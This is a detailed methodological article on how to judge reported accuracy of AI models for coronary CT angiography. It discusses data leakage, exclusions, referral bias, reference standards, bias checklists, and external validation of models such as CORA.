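In a hypothetical study, 500 patients supply six images each, and every image is labeled with the patient's diagnosis. A researcher shuffles the 3,000 images, trains a classifier on 70% of them and tests it on the other 30%. About 99.8% of the test images will have at least one other image from the same patient in the training set, because the chance that a patient's other five images all land in the test set is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

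Now take a program that knows nothing about arteries but can recognise which patient an image comes from. It copies the label it saw in training and guesses when it has none to copy:

accuracy = 0.998 × 100% + 0.002 × 50% = 99.9%.

If the researcher had put 350 patients in the training set and the other 150 in the test set, the same program would have scored 50%.

If the same patients appear in the training and test sets, a real network would probably classify some test images by detecting disease and others by recognising the patient and repeating the label it saw in training. If it is right for 75% of new patients and recognises the patient in half of the test images, it will score 87.5% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 75%), which would not look suspicious. Body shape, image noise and the brightness of the dye could all help a network to recognise a patient. Repeating the label works less well when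 each image shows a different artery, since one person can have both healthy and diseased arteries.

The warning signs of leakage between the training and test sets are a test set counted in images instead of patients, a "random split" with no mention of patients, and rotated or sharpened copies made before the split. Sait and Dutta's 70/30 split, with six versions of each artery image, may have had this problem. Alshdaifat and colleagues list potential leakage among the weaknesses of the studies they reviewed, but don't say which studies.

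Images from the same patient can end up in both the development set and the test set. Eschen, Banasik and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Automated stenosis estimation of coronary angiographies using end-to-end learning* by using 14,235 patients for development and a different 5,179 for testing. Their Danish model reads invasive angiograms, which are X-ray films rather than CT scans, but the risk is the same because one examination produces about 18 films.

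They also dealt with two less obvious kinds of leakage. The team removed films made during or after treatment because these can show a guide wire, and a network could learn to detect the wire instead of the narrowing that led a cardiologist to insert it. They chose the model's cut-off on a separate validation group because choosing it on the test patients would have fitted it to the same cases used to judge it.

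An external test removes most of the risk of shared patients, unless some people attended both hospitals.

### Scans removed before testing

Researchers often exclude hard-to-read scans and patients with stents (metal tubes that hold an artery open) or bypass grafts. The resulting accuracy applies only to the patients who remain.

*Coronary Artery Stenosis and High-Risk Plaque* (Ihdayhid, Sehly and colleagues, 2024) tested a fully automatic system on CCTA. The team's affiliations include the company Artrya. They excluded scans with stents, grafts, unusual coronary anatomy, motion that made the images unreadable, or dye that was too faint or too bright. The paper gives a number for only some of these exclusions, reporting that 25 of 794 test patients were removed for poor images, poor dye filling or unusual anatomy. Stents and grafts aren't among the reasons listed for those 25, so the team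 had apparently removed such patients earlier, and the paper doesn't report how many.

When a paper gives the number of excluded patients, a reader can calculate how much the exclusions might have affected the results. For a stenosis of 50% or more, the system had a per-patient specificity of 83% among 502 patients without one, so it correctly cleared about 417. Excluded patients can be counted as false positives because an unreadable scan also leads to another test. If all 25 had no such stenosis, specificity would be 417 ÷ 527, or 79%, so the exclusions could have raised it by at most four percentage points. A reader can't calculate this limit for the patients with stents and grafts.

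Heavy calcium matters more, because it is common and makes CT much less reliable. Alshdaifat and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of CCTA fell from 99.8% for the least calcified plaques to 67.9% for the most calcified. If a quarter of the negative cases in a clinic had the most calcified plaques and the rest had the least, overall specificity would be about 92%. A study that left out the heavily calcified quarter would report 99.8%. Ihdayhid and colleagues included heavily calcified patients, and 26% of their test patients had a calcium score above 400, which is high.

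Some studies exclude single images rather than whole patients. In their review, Alshdaifat and colleagues criticise Kim and colleagues' Korean study of emergency patients for leaving out unreadable reformatted vessel images. The study's external AUC is therefore weak evidence of performance on scans with motion or heavy calcification, which are common in emergency departments. In another series cited in the review, 41.3% of CCTA scans had some kind of artefact, though many were presumably still readable.

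A good paper has a flow chart that starts with everyone who was scanned and shows how many were excluded for each reason. If the entry criteria include a phrase such as "scans of diagnostic quality", some patients were excluded before the count began.

### Patients chosen by referral to ICA

Because doctors mostly refer patients for ICA when they already suspect disease, studies that require both CCTA and ICA usually have a high prevalence of disease. *Added Diagnostic Value of Stress CT Perfusion to Coronary CT Angiography*, in which people read the CCTA scans, included 68 patients who had an invasive reference test. With a 70% stenosis cut-off, CCTA had a sensitivity of 77.6% and a specificity of 78.9%. These figures are consistent with CCTA correctly classifying 38 of 49 patients with disease and 15 of 19 without it, so 72% of the group had disease. Nineteen patients without disease are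 also too few to estimate specificity reliably, as its 95% confidence interval of 54% to 94% shows.

Referral can also distort sensitivity and specificity. If doctors mostly refer patients whose CT looks abnormal, few of the patients whose disease CT missed will have catheter angiography, and nobody counts the rest as missed.

The hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 people have a CCTA and 200 of them have a stenosis. Doctors send 90% of the people with a positive result and 10% of those with a negative result to ICA.

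| | Everyone scanned | Only those sent for ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, classifier positive | 180 | 162 |
| Diseased, classifier negative | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, classifier positive | 160 | 144 |
| Healthy, classifier negative | 640 | 64 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 44% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 31% |

In general, if a is the share of positive patients referred and b the share of negative ones,

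measured sensitivity = a × sensitivity ÷ [a × sensitivity + b × (1 − sensitivity)]

measured specificity = b × specificity ÷ [b × specificity + a × (1 − specificity)].

The example exaggerates the distortion because it assumes the classifier always agrees with the doctor who decides on referral. The less they agree, the smaller the distortion. Xu and colleagues' high sensitivity and low specificity fit the same pattern, but heavy calcium in referred patients could also explain them. Yu and colleagues found high specificity even though most of their patients had disease, so the pattern doesn't always occur.

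Selection also changes how hard the cases are. Eschen and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.903 on test patients from its own hospital, who included people with healthy arteries and people with severe disease in several vessels. At an outside hospital, the AUC was 0.833. The patients there had all undergone ICA after a suspicious CT scan, and more of them had intermediate narrowings. The team then selected 499 patients from their own hospital who resembled the outside group. The AUC for these patients was 0.849, so most of the drop occurred without a change of hospital.

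When the team used FFR as the reference, the AUC was instead lower at the home hospital (0.651) than at the outside hospital (0.780). A likely reason is that the home hospital's cardiologists measured FFR mainly in borderline narrowings, where normal flow is harder to tell from limited flow, while the outside hospital measured it wherever it was technically possible.

Researchers can make a test too easy by choosing unusually healthy controls. Alshdaifat and colleagues point to a study of electrocardiograms whose comparison group was healthy people aged 18 to 39. A classifier can tell these people from heart patients partly by signs of age.

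The description of the patients usually shows whether they were selected by referral. "Patients who underwent both CCTA and ICA" means that they were, particularly if the researchers collected the cases from old records. A study avoids the resulting bias only if patients have the reference test regardless of what their CT shows.

### Human help before the score is taken

A published score may reflect the combined performance of the software and a person. One CT examination usually produces several series of images, reconstructed at different moments of the heartbeat, and someone may choose the sharpest. Someone may also redraw an artery's centreline or correct the outline of its channel before the software calculates the stenosis.

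Ihdayhid and colleagues describe human help in three systems that they compare with their own. In a 2021 study by Choi and colleagues, a trained technician reviewed the AI analysis and adjusted the outlines. Lin and colleagues' system needed centrelines that a person had helped to trace. In a study by Khasanova and colleagues, an analyst checked and selected the series and edited the outlines. The comparison favours Ihdayhid and colleagues' own product, but readers can check these procedures in the original papers.

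Suppose that software alone finds 80 of 100 diseased patients, and finds another 10 after a technician corrects badly traced arteries. The reported sensitivity is 90%. That figure applies to a hospital that buys the service with the technician included, but a hospital that runs the software alone should expect 80%. If the technician had seen the ICA result, neither hospital could rely on the 90%, because the result could have influenced the corrections.

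Human help is acceptable in a study if it matches the help given in actual use. Mihalcioiu and colleagues report that an expert consensus from the Society of Cardiovascular Computed Tomography calls for experienced readers to check all automated measurements. Ideally, a paper gives the score before and after correction, how many cases the technician changed, and how long it took.

The wording used to describe human involvement can mislead. "Semi-automatic", "quality control" and "analyst review" all indicate that a person took part. Ihdayhid and colleagues call their system "unsupervised" because nobody intervenes while it runs. In machine learning the word normally means training without labels, but experts had outlined the vessels in the system's training scans by hand. People can also help before the software starts. The Swedish model that read reformatted vessel images depended on radiologists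 who had already found and straightened the arteries.

### What counts as the right answer

Expert reading is the cheapest reference standard, but it is also the least independent because blurred calcium on a scan can cause the expert and the classifier to make the same error.

Experts also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. *Observer variability in the assessment of CT coronary angiography*, a substudy of the Scottish trial SCOT-HEART, classified patients as having obstructive, non-obstructive or no disease. Two readers agreed on 81% of patients, and one reader's first and second readings agreed on 87%.

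Scoring a second expert against the first, as if the second were a classifier, shows how disagreement between readers affects a score. In Verpalen and colleagues' study, the first reader found a stenosis of 70% or more in 14 of 49 patients. The second reader found 12 of those 14 and flagged 2 of the other 35, for a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. A classifier with the same figures might be as good as an expert, but the test could not show whether it was better.

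Ihdayhid and colleagues had four expert readers but used a single reading of each scan as the reference standard. Their system gave the same CAD-RADS grade as the reader for 55.5% of patients. Without a second reading, nobody can tell how many of the disagreements were the system's errors rather than the reader's.

The largest comparison of readings comes from PROMISE, a North American trial in people with stable chest pain. Readers at 193 local sites and a central core laboratory disagreed in 16% of 4,347 patients on whether there was a stenosis of 50% or more, as *Artificial intelligence-based coronary computed tomography angiography quantification of atherosclerosis burden* correctly reports. The core laboratory found such a stenosis in 41% fewer patients than the sites did (595 instead of 1,000). Mihalcioiu and colleagues misread the 41% when they state that certified readers in PROMISE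 misclassified the severity of stenosis in 41% of cases.

| | Core laboratory: 50% or more | Core laboratory: under 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site: 50% or more | 456 | 544 | 1,000 |
| Site: under 50% | 139 | 3,208 | 3,347 |
| Total | 595 | 3,752 | 4,347 |

The correct figure of 16% is still large enough to invalidate a test. If a classifier matched every core laboratory reading, it would have a sensitivity of 100% when scored against the core laboratory, but a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 96% when scored against the sites. To a developer who trained on local reports, the classifier would appear to miss more than half of the disease.

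The core laboratory was probably closer to the truth. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the laboratory's readings agreed better with QCA, and that one of the researchers suggested conscious or unconscious biases may push a reader to report more disease when a narrowing could be 45% or just over 50%. Doctors may consider missing a real stenosis worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Classifiers trained on routine reports could learn the same bias.

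QCA also depends on people, who choose the frame and correct the outline. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, which like the Danish study concerns invasive angiograms, describes a careful procedure. Two cardiologists measured each narrowing independently without seeing the model's output, and a third settled differences of 20% or more. If a paper mentions only "QCA", one person may have made the measurements.

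Mihalcioiu and colleagues report that only about half of the stenoses seen on CCTA limit blood flow. Even a classifier that measured every artery's width perfectly would therefore produce many false positives when tested against FFR.

Eschen and colleagues tested their model for invasive angiograms against all three reference standards, using patients from the same outside hospital. They also tested cardiologists' visual readings against QCA and FFR.

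| Reference standard | Patients | Model's AUC | Visual reading's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reading, stenosis above 70% (left main above 50%) | 608 | 0.833 | – |
| QCA, stenosis above 70% | 359 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| FFR of 0.80 or less | 439 | 0.780 | 0.848 |

The model scored highest against visual reading, which is also what it had learned from. Its three scores differ only slightly, though, and each comes from a different set of patients, so the choice of reference may not explain all of the differences. The model was clearly better than cardiologists' visual reading when both were judged against QCA, but clearly worse when they were judged against FFR, so either result reported alone would be true but incomplete.

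The FFR comparison probably overstates the cardiologists' accuracy, because they usually recorded their visual estimate after measuring FFR, and the measurement could influence the estimate. A fair comparison needs readers who don't know the reference result, and a paper should report whether readers knew it.

### What PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-2 ask

Reviewers use standard checklists to judge whether a study's design could have biased its result. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for prediction models, including those built with AI. QUADAS-2, from 2011, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy in general. Both divide a study into four domains, and reviewers rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear.

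Reviewers can use QUADAS-2 to check whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample and avoided inappropriate exclusions. They also check whether the researchers set the cut-off in advance and interpreted the test under study without knowing the reference result. For the reference standard, they check whether it was likely to be correct and whether its readers were unaware of the result of the test under study. The last domain, flow and timing, covers whether all patients had the same reference test within a reasonable interval of the test under study and whether the analysis included everyone.

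PROBAST+AI has four domains, which are participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome (here, the diagnosis) and the analysis. Reviewers assess each domain twice, once for how the model was developed and once for how it was tested. The analysis domain, which QUADAS-2 lacks, covers sample size, missing data, overfitting and the choice of performance measures, including calibration.

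| Possible fault | Where PROBAST+AI covers it | Where QUADAS-2 covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Analysis | No domain of its own |
| Removed scans | Participants; analysis | Patient selection; flow and timing |
| Selection by referral to ICA | Participants | Patient selection; flow and timing |
| Human help | Predictors | Index test (the test under study) |
| Weak reference standard | Outcome | Reference standard |

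A study with badly leaking data could therefore get four low ratings under QUADAS-2.

### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

Alshdaifat and colleagues used PROBAST+AI to assess 11 studies and rated the risk of bias as high in 10 (90.9%) and unclear in the other. Six of the studies were on electrocardiograms and five were on CCTA. Two of the five CCTA studies (40%) had an external test.

The review rates a whole study high-risk if any one domain is high-risk, and the 90.9% comes almost entirely from the analysis domain. Analysis was high-risk in 10 of the 11 studies because of serious weaknesses such as poor handling of missing data, whereas predictors were low-risk in all 11 and participants in 10. None of the 11 published full calibration curves.

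One reviewer selected the studies, extracted the data and made all the ratings, so errors were more likely than with the usual two reviewers. Some ratings also seem inconsistent with the review's own text. It criticises Kim and colleagues for removing unreadable images and the electrocardiogram study for its young controls, yet it rates only one study as high-risk in the participants category. The search required terms such as "coronary artery disease" in the title, so it could miss papers that used "coronary stenosis" instead. The 90.9% figure is a good reason for caution about these 11 papers, but it is only a rough estimate for the field.

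*Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-assisted CTA for the assessment of atherosclerosis plaque* (Jie, Fan and colleagues, 2024) also reviews 11 studies and reports a pooled AUC of 0.96. Its abstract describes the risk of bias as low, but its own QUADAS-2 ratings don't support that.

| QUADAS-2 domain | Low | Unclear | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Index test | 7 | 4 | 0 |
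| Reference standard | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Flow and timing | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Only two of the 11 studies were low-risk for patient selection, so at most two can have been low-risk in every domain. Two others were high-risk for patient selection and the other seven were unclear, which usually means that the paper didn't report enough to judge. Jie and colleagues judged the evidence credible because only two studies were high-risk, but an unclear rating is no sign that the researchers chose their patients well. On a second checklist, for studies that extract numerical features from images, the same 11 studies earned an average of 24.7% of the available points.

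The two reviews have no study in common, so they don't disagree about any particular paper. Jie and colleagues covered earlier work, including two studies of neck arteries and several of commercial software. The rest of the disagreement comes from the checklists and from how each team combined its ratings into an overall judgement. QUADAS-2, which Jie and colleagues used, doesn't cover the analysis, where Alshdaifat and colleagues found most of the problems. If Jie and colleagues had combined their ratings by Alshdaifat and colleagues' rule, two studies would have been high-risk and at least seven others unclear.

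The pooled AUC's confidence interval of 0.94 to 0.97 is also too narrow, because Jie and colleagues treated repeated entries for the same patients as independent. They counted 21 "trials" in their 11 studies by entering the same patients several times, for instance once for each stenosis cut-off. Choi and colleagues' 232 patients appear four times, and altogether 1,484 people account for 3,621 entries.

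Reviewers can also choose an unsuitable checklist. Shrivastava, Kashikar and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review on deep learning-enabled coronary CT angiography*, judged ten studies with a Cochrane tool designed for randomised trials. The tool covers how researchers assigned patients to treatments, which does not apply when every patient has a scan. The review reports that 61.67% of the articles had a low risk of bias, which is impossible with ten articles. The figure matches 37 of 60 ratings, six for each study, so it is probably the percentage of ratings, rather than articles, that were low risk.

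## Research models tested outside the hospital that trained them

An external test result is hard to interpret without an internal one. A classifier with an AUC of 0.87 at a new hospital may have scored the same at its training hospital, or it may have scored 0.95 there. The best evidence therefore comes from testing the same unchanged model both inside and outside its training hospital. Both tests need to use the same task, unit (patient, vessel or segment) and kind of reference standard, because changing any of these can affect the score as much as changing the hospital.

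Few papers report both internal and external test results for the same model. The abstracts of the two externally tested CCTA studies in Alshdaifat and colleagues' review give only the external result. The research model *CORA* has a nearly complete set of paired results, with confidence intervals.

### Reading the difference between two results

Each result comes from a limited number of patients, so two results would differ a little even if the model worked equally well in both places. When the two groups contain different people, a reader can estimate the uncertainty of the difference from the published 95% confidence intervals:

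margin of the difference = √(m₁² + m₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are half the widths of the two intervals.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) at the hospital that trained it and 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77) at another hospital. The drop is 0.06. The two margins of error, 0.04 and 0.03, combine to give a margin of 0.05 for the drop, so its interval is 0.01 to 0.11. The drop is probably real even though the two original intervals overlap, which readers often take to mean that there is no difference.

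When a measured drop in performance could be due to chance, the model may still perform worse at the new hospital. If the interval for the drop runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the true drop could be as large as 0.15, and the test was too small to rule that out.

A pair of scores also shows only the size of the change, not its cause. In Eschen and colleagues' study, for example, most of the drop appeared even when the hospital stayed the same.

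### How CORA learned from artificial plaques

Hospitals store many scans, but experts have labelled few of them. A team at Northwestern University in Chicago therefore trained *CORA* first on unlabelled scans (pretraining), then on a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning).

In pretraining, a program outlines the coronary arteries and cuts out a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, 48 mm on each side, centred on a point in an artery. It inserts artificial plaque made of one to three overlapping blobs into this cube. Artificial calcified plaque has a brightness of 800 to 1,500 Hounsfield units (the CT scale, on which water is 0), and non-calcified plaque has 30 to 90. The network is trained to mark the voxels that the program changed. Their locations are already known, so nobody has to label them.

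Plaque fills very little of each cube, and a network could score well by marking nothing. One part of the training penalty prevents this:

penalty = 1 − TP ÷ (TP + 0.1 × FP + 0.9 × FN).

TP is the amount of plaque correctly marked, FP the amount of healthy tissue marked by mistake, and FN the amount of plaque missed. The developers weighted missed plaque nine times as heavily as false positives to make the network over-sensitive. On real scans, before fine-tuning, it marked the real plaques along with many harmless spots, so they had to fine-tune it to exclude those spots.

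Some of the pretraining scans contain real plaque, which the program treats as healthy. The developers argue that this does little harm because most cubes contain no plaque. This is uncertain because each cube follows an artery for up to about 5 cm, and 59% of the patients in the labelled training set had calcified plaque. The later results show that the network learned something useful despite these errors.

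The team fine-tuned the model on data from 2,220 patients at Northwestern Memorial Hospital. The labels came from two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which extracted from the radiologists' reports whether each kind of plaque was present. An expert settled the cases where their outputs differed. Both language models were more than 99% accurate on a sample of 200 reports, but that figure does not measure whether the radiologists had identified the plaque correctly.

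### CORA inside and outside its training hospital

The table compares results for the 555 test patients from Northwestern Memorial and the 2,108 from the eight other hospitals. The last column is calculated with the formula for the margin of a difference.

| Task | AUC inside | AUC outside | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcified plaque | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.94) | 0.01 (−0.015 to 0.035) |
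| Non-calcified plaque | 0.79 (0.75 to 0.83) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) | 0.08 (0.035 to 0.125) |
| Heart event within 30 days, from images alone | 0.74 (0.66 to 0.81) | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.06 (−0.025 to 0.145) |

The model lost little or no accuracy on calcified plaque, and a loss of more than about four points is unlikely. Its accuracy on non-calcified plaque almost certainly did fall. The AUC dropped from 0.79 to 0.71, which cut the model's lead over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) by more than a quarter. The results differed between the two tasks even though the network and the patients were the same, so a claim that a model "generalises" should always name the task.

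The third row covers cardiac death, heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow. The loss of 0.06 is nearly as large as the one for non-calcified plaque, but only 48 of the 555 internal patients had an event, so the loss could be due to chance or could be as large as 0.14. The model may partly be predicting doctors' decisions, since a severe narrowing on the scan is a reason to order a procedure.

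With clinical information such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol added, the model performed about as well outside the training hospital (AUC 0.76) as inside it (0.75). The developers suggest that clinical information helps most where patients differ from those in the training set. They may be right, but the study did not test this explanation, and clinical information alone had an AUC of only 0.64 outside.

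### What the pretraining added

To measure the benefit of pretraining, the team also trained the same network from random weights. Inside Northwestern Memorial, the network without pretraining had an AUC of 0.74 (0.70 to 0.78) for calcified plaque and 0.65 (0.60 to 0.70) for non-calcified plaque. Pretraining raised these AUCs by 0.20 and 0.14. For the outside hospitals, the preprint plots curves for the network without pretraining and reports that CORA did better, but the text doesn't give that network's AUC.

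The network trained from scratch is a weak baseline. Calcium is among the brightest things in a heart scan, and Candemir and colleagues' network reached 0.91 for any plaque after training on far fewer patients. However, their network worked on straightened arteries, with a label for each one. The scratch network had to find plaque in a whole scan with only two labels per patient, so the gain of 0.20 partly reflects the difficulty of that task.

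A fairer comparison is with other ways of pretraining. The team tried three, called MAE, VolumeFusion and VoCo, which teach a network about general anatomy instead of disease. MAE, for example, hides parts of a scan and trains the network to fill them in. All three used the same scans, network size and computing budget as CORA. These are the AUCs at the eight outside hospitals:

| Pretraining method | Calcified plaque | Non-calcified plaque |
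|---|---|---|
| CORA | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| VoCo | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| VolumeFusion | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| MAE | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The preprint labels the three rivals' higher AUCs as non-calcified, but its labels are almost certainly swapped, so the table reverses them. If the preprint's labels were right, VoCo and VolumeFusion would have beaten CORA's 0.71 on non-calcified plaque, yet the preprint reports that CORA was significantly better in every comparison. It also states that the rivals' AUCs were consistently below 0.70, but only three of the six are.

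CORA's developers conclude that its advantage was largest outside the training hospital. Readers cannot check this for plaque, because the text does not give the three rivals' AUCs at the training hospital. For heart events, CORA's lead over the rival pretraining methods grew from 0.07 at the training hospital to at least 0.09 outside it, but its lead over a simple model that used only clinical information shrank from 0.13 to 0.04.

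### How external the eight hospitals were

All nine hospitals belong to Northwestern Medicine and used scanners from three manufacturers (Siemens, GE and Canon), so the test covers some variety in equipment. But hospitals in one health system may share scanning routines and reporting habits, so an unrelated hospital could be a harder test.

The pretraining scans may also have included patients from the eight outside test hospitals. The scans came from a pool of 12,801 patients at all nine hospitals. The team removed the 555 internal and 2,108 external test patients, which left 10,138. Of these, 2,220 were the labelled patients from Northwestern Memorial. The team had excluded the other 7,918 from the plaque study, for example because they had had bypass surgery, and the preprint does not describe removing those who came from the eight test hospitals.

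The network was therefore probably pretrained on images from these hospitals' scanners, although not on the test patients' scans or any of the hospitals' labels. CORA's test is external only for fine-tuning, and the pretraining may have improved its results on the outside scans. The comparison with MAE, VolumeFusion and VoCo is still fair because they had the same advantage.

Two passages in the revised preprint still give the number of pretraining scans as 12,801 instead of 10,138. The difference matters because the larger set would include every test patient. According to the methods description, the team removed those patients, which leaves exactly 10,138 scans, so the larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

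### The stenosis result was not external

CORA's developers also fine-tuned the model to find individual stenoses. They report an F1 score of 0.684, where

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity).

Per lesion, the PPV was 69.4% and the sensitivity was 67.5%. Training from scratch gave an F1 of 0.549, and the best competing method, VoCo, gave 0.612.

This score has no external result to compare it with, because the 348 scans came from the Northwestern Medicine system and the preprint does not describe any of them as external. It calls the same 556 stenoses both the test material and the "entire fine-tuning dataset", so some scans were presumably used for training, but it does not state how many remained for the test.

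The test was also lenient, counting a mark as correct if it overlapped the real lesion by more than 10 voxels (just over 1 cubic millimetre). Every scan contained at least one stenosis of 25% or more, so the result does not indicate how often the model would raise a false alarm in a patient with clear arteries. The good external results for calcified plaque are not evidence that CORA detects stenosis well at other hospitals.

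### External results without an internal partner

In *Diagnostic performance of deep learning-based vessel extraction and stenosis detection*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a system on 374 patients from five sites, with ICA as the reference. Alshdaifat and colleagues identify its network as a dual-head ResNet (one with two outputs) and classify the test as external. Used alone, the system had a per-patient sensitivity of 93.55% and specificity of 59.57%.

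Only one division of the 374 patients fits both percentages, with 186 who had obstructive disease and 188 who did not. The system detected disease in 174 of the 186 and correctly ruled it out in only 112 of the 188. The negative predictive value (NPV) was 90% in this group, where about half the patients had obstructive disease. At a prevalence of 20%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an NPV of 97%. Specificity was the weak point, since 76 of the 250 positive results were false. Per vessel, sensitivity was lower (83%) and specificity higher (80%), as is usual when results are counted by vessel rather than by patient.

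Twelve radiologists also read the scans with and without the system. With it, their AUC per patient rose from 0.81 to 0.82, and only the inexperienced readers improved. The larger benefit was speed, as the system cut the average time to prepare the images and write the report from about 13 minutes to 3.

*Development and validation of deep learning model* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied people who came to Korean emergency departments with acute chest pain. The researchers trained the object-detection network YOLOv4 on 378 patients from one hospital and tested it on 298 from three others. Someone had to prepare 15 reformatted images of each major artery by hand. The AUC for detecting a stenosis of 50% or more was 0.871 per patient and 0.919 per artery. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a 2026 review, gives the confidence intervals as 0.833 to 0.906 and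 0.893 to 0.942.

The abstract reports 82 test patients with obstructive disease, but its percentages fit 90. If there were 90, the network detected 84 of them and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 208 patients, which matches the reported sensitivity (93.3%), specificity (80.7%), PPV (67.7%) and NPV (96.6%). No whole number of detected patients out of 82 gives a sensitivity of 93.3%.

According to the review, these results suggest that doctors could safely defer catheterisation in patients at low to moderate risk. The evidence for this is weak because six of the 174 negative results were wrong, especially since the team had excluded unreadable images. A test on stored scans also cannot show what would have happened to those six patients if their catheterisation had been deferred.

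It is tempting to line up the external AUCs of Yang and colleagues' system (0.77, as Alshdaifat and colleagues list it), Kim and colleagues' (0.871) and CORA (0.93 for calcified plaque). Apart from the difference in tasks, the first two figures appear to be a different kind of AUC. If a test gives only yes-or-no answers, many pairs of patients tie, and counting each tie as half gives

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2.

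With a single cut-off, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is (0.936 + 0.596) ÷ 2 = 0.77 for Yang and colleagues and 0.871 for Kim and colleagues, whose counts were 84 in 90 and 168 in 208. Both match the listed values. An AUC that uses a model's full range of scores is normally higher, so these two figures may understate how well the networks rank patients.

### Models that measure plaque

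Lin, Manral and colleagues (2022) trained a network to measure plaque volume and percentage stenosis in *Deep learning-enabled coronary CT angiography for plaque and stenosis quantification*. Their data came from 11 sites and, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*, covered 1,196 patients with 6,946 lesions. They trained the network on 921 patients and compared its measurements with experts' measurements in other patients, some of them from external sites.

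The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement where 1 means identical measurements, was 0.88 for stenosis and 0.96 for plaque volume. In an early report of the work, 162 of the 262 test patients came from external sites, but the ICCs were calculated for all 262 together, so it is unclear whether agreement was worse at those sites.

ICCs need care even when they come in pairs. In its simplest form,

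ICC = variance between patients ÷ (variance between patients + variance due to disagreement).

Suppose plaque volumes at one hospital have a standard deviation of 200 mm³, and the differences between software and expert measurements have a standard deviation of 45 mm³. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 200² ÷ (200² + 45²) = 0.95. At a second hospital, the differences are the same size, but the patients are more alike, with a standard deviation of 60 mm³. The ICC there is 0.64, although the software is just as accurate. A few patients with very severe disease can also give inaccurate software a high ICC.

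In *Development and validation of a novel deep learning coronary artery plaque quantification model*, Malmqvist, Jernberg and colleagues (2026) tested their software, QuantiPlaque, on 99 scans from a Swedish population study that had supplied no training data. Agreement with expert measurements of total plaque volume was good overall (ICC 0.95), but in individual patients the software's figure could be anywhere from about 102 mm³ below the expert's to 85 mm³ above it, or further off in about one patient in 20.

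Agreement also varied by artery. The ICC was 0.93 in the left anterior descending artery and only 0.66 in the circumflex, where the software sometimes reported plaque that the expert had not seen. In the right coronary artery, the ICC was 0.96 but the rank correlation was 0.54. The high ICC there is probably due mostly to a few patients with a lot of plaque.

QuantiPlaque was tested on scans from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data, but all of them came from a scanner model already represented in that data, the Siemens Definition Flash. This scanner model had produced 140 of the 860 scans used to train the first of QuantiPlaque's two networks. The team excluded 16 of 115 scans because of severe artefacts. They reported no internal test result for comparison, because they used all their other data for training and tuning.

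PlaqueSegNet may have lost no accuracy in external testing. Hall (2026), in *Quantifying Coronary Plaque on CCTA*, reports that the model's ICC with expert readers and with intravascular ultrasound was above 0.90 in four separate datasets. This is encouraging because a model that depended heavily on one hospital's scans would be unlikely to reach that level in all four. But an ICC above 0.90 throughout could still include a fall from 0.98 to 0.91, so separate internal and external values would be more informative.

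Agreement figures leave out scans that the software could not process. *An Automated Framework Integrating Deep Learning and Anatomical Reasoning for Cardiac Phenotyping From CCTA*, a November 2026 preprint, reports that its software produced a complete set of candidate arteries for 31.4% of external scans, or 45.8% with different settings, even though it had outlined arteries accurately in the internal test. If software completes 46% of scans and is right about 95% of those, only 44% of all patients get a correct result, so an external test should report both the completion rate and the accuracy on completed scans.

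### Tests that only sound external

A multicentre study does not always test its model at a new hospital. *Deep Learning Optimizes the Diagnostic Performance of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 786 patients from four Chinese hospitals and randomly put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. The test was therefore internal, because each hospital could supply patients to both sets.

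The test is still useful because all the patients had calcium scores above 300, which makes their scans hard to classify. With QCA as the reference, the model's per-patient specificity was 74%, against 57% for radiologists. Its specificity on the training patients was 82.5%. Shi and colleagues describe the gap as slight and take it as a sign of good generalisability. Comparing training and test patients from the same four hospitals can reveal overfitting, but not how the model would perform at a fifth hospital.

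In *Deep learning-based assessment of coronary artery disease using curved-multiplanar reconstruction*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed their model on scans made at one Korean hospital from 2014 to 2020 and tested it on 824 patients scanned there in 2021 and 2022. Sensitivity per vessel was 84% and NPV 98%. They call this test set "time-independent". Testing on later patients is more demanding than a random split because equipment and practices change over the years, but this is also an internal test because all the scans came from the same hospital.

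### Models that write the report

Some newer models write a full report of the scan instead of choosing a category. *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models of this kind on 818 patients from four Chinese hospitals.

Ye and colleagues' scoring program breaks each report into findings, recording the vessel, segment, abnormality and severity, and compares these with the radiologist's report. They set the weight of each item using 70 reports that experts had scored. On another 30 reports, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' scores, where 1 is perfect. When experts chose the better of two reports, the program made the same choice in 115 of 160 cases (72%). The 100 scored reports all came from one hospital and one model, C2RG, so the program may be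 less reliable on reports from other hospitals or models.

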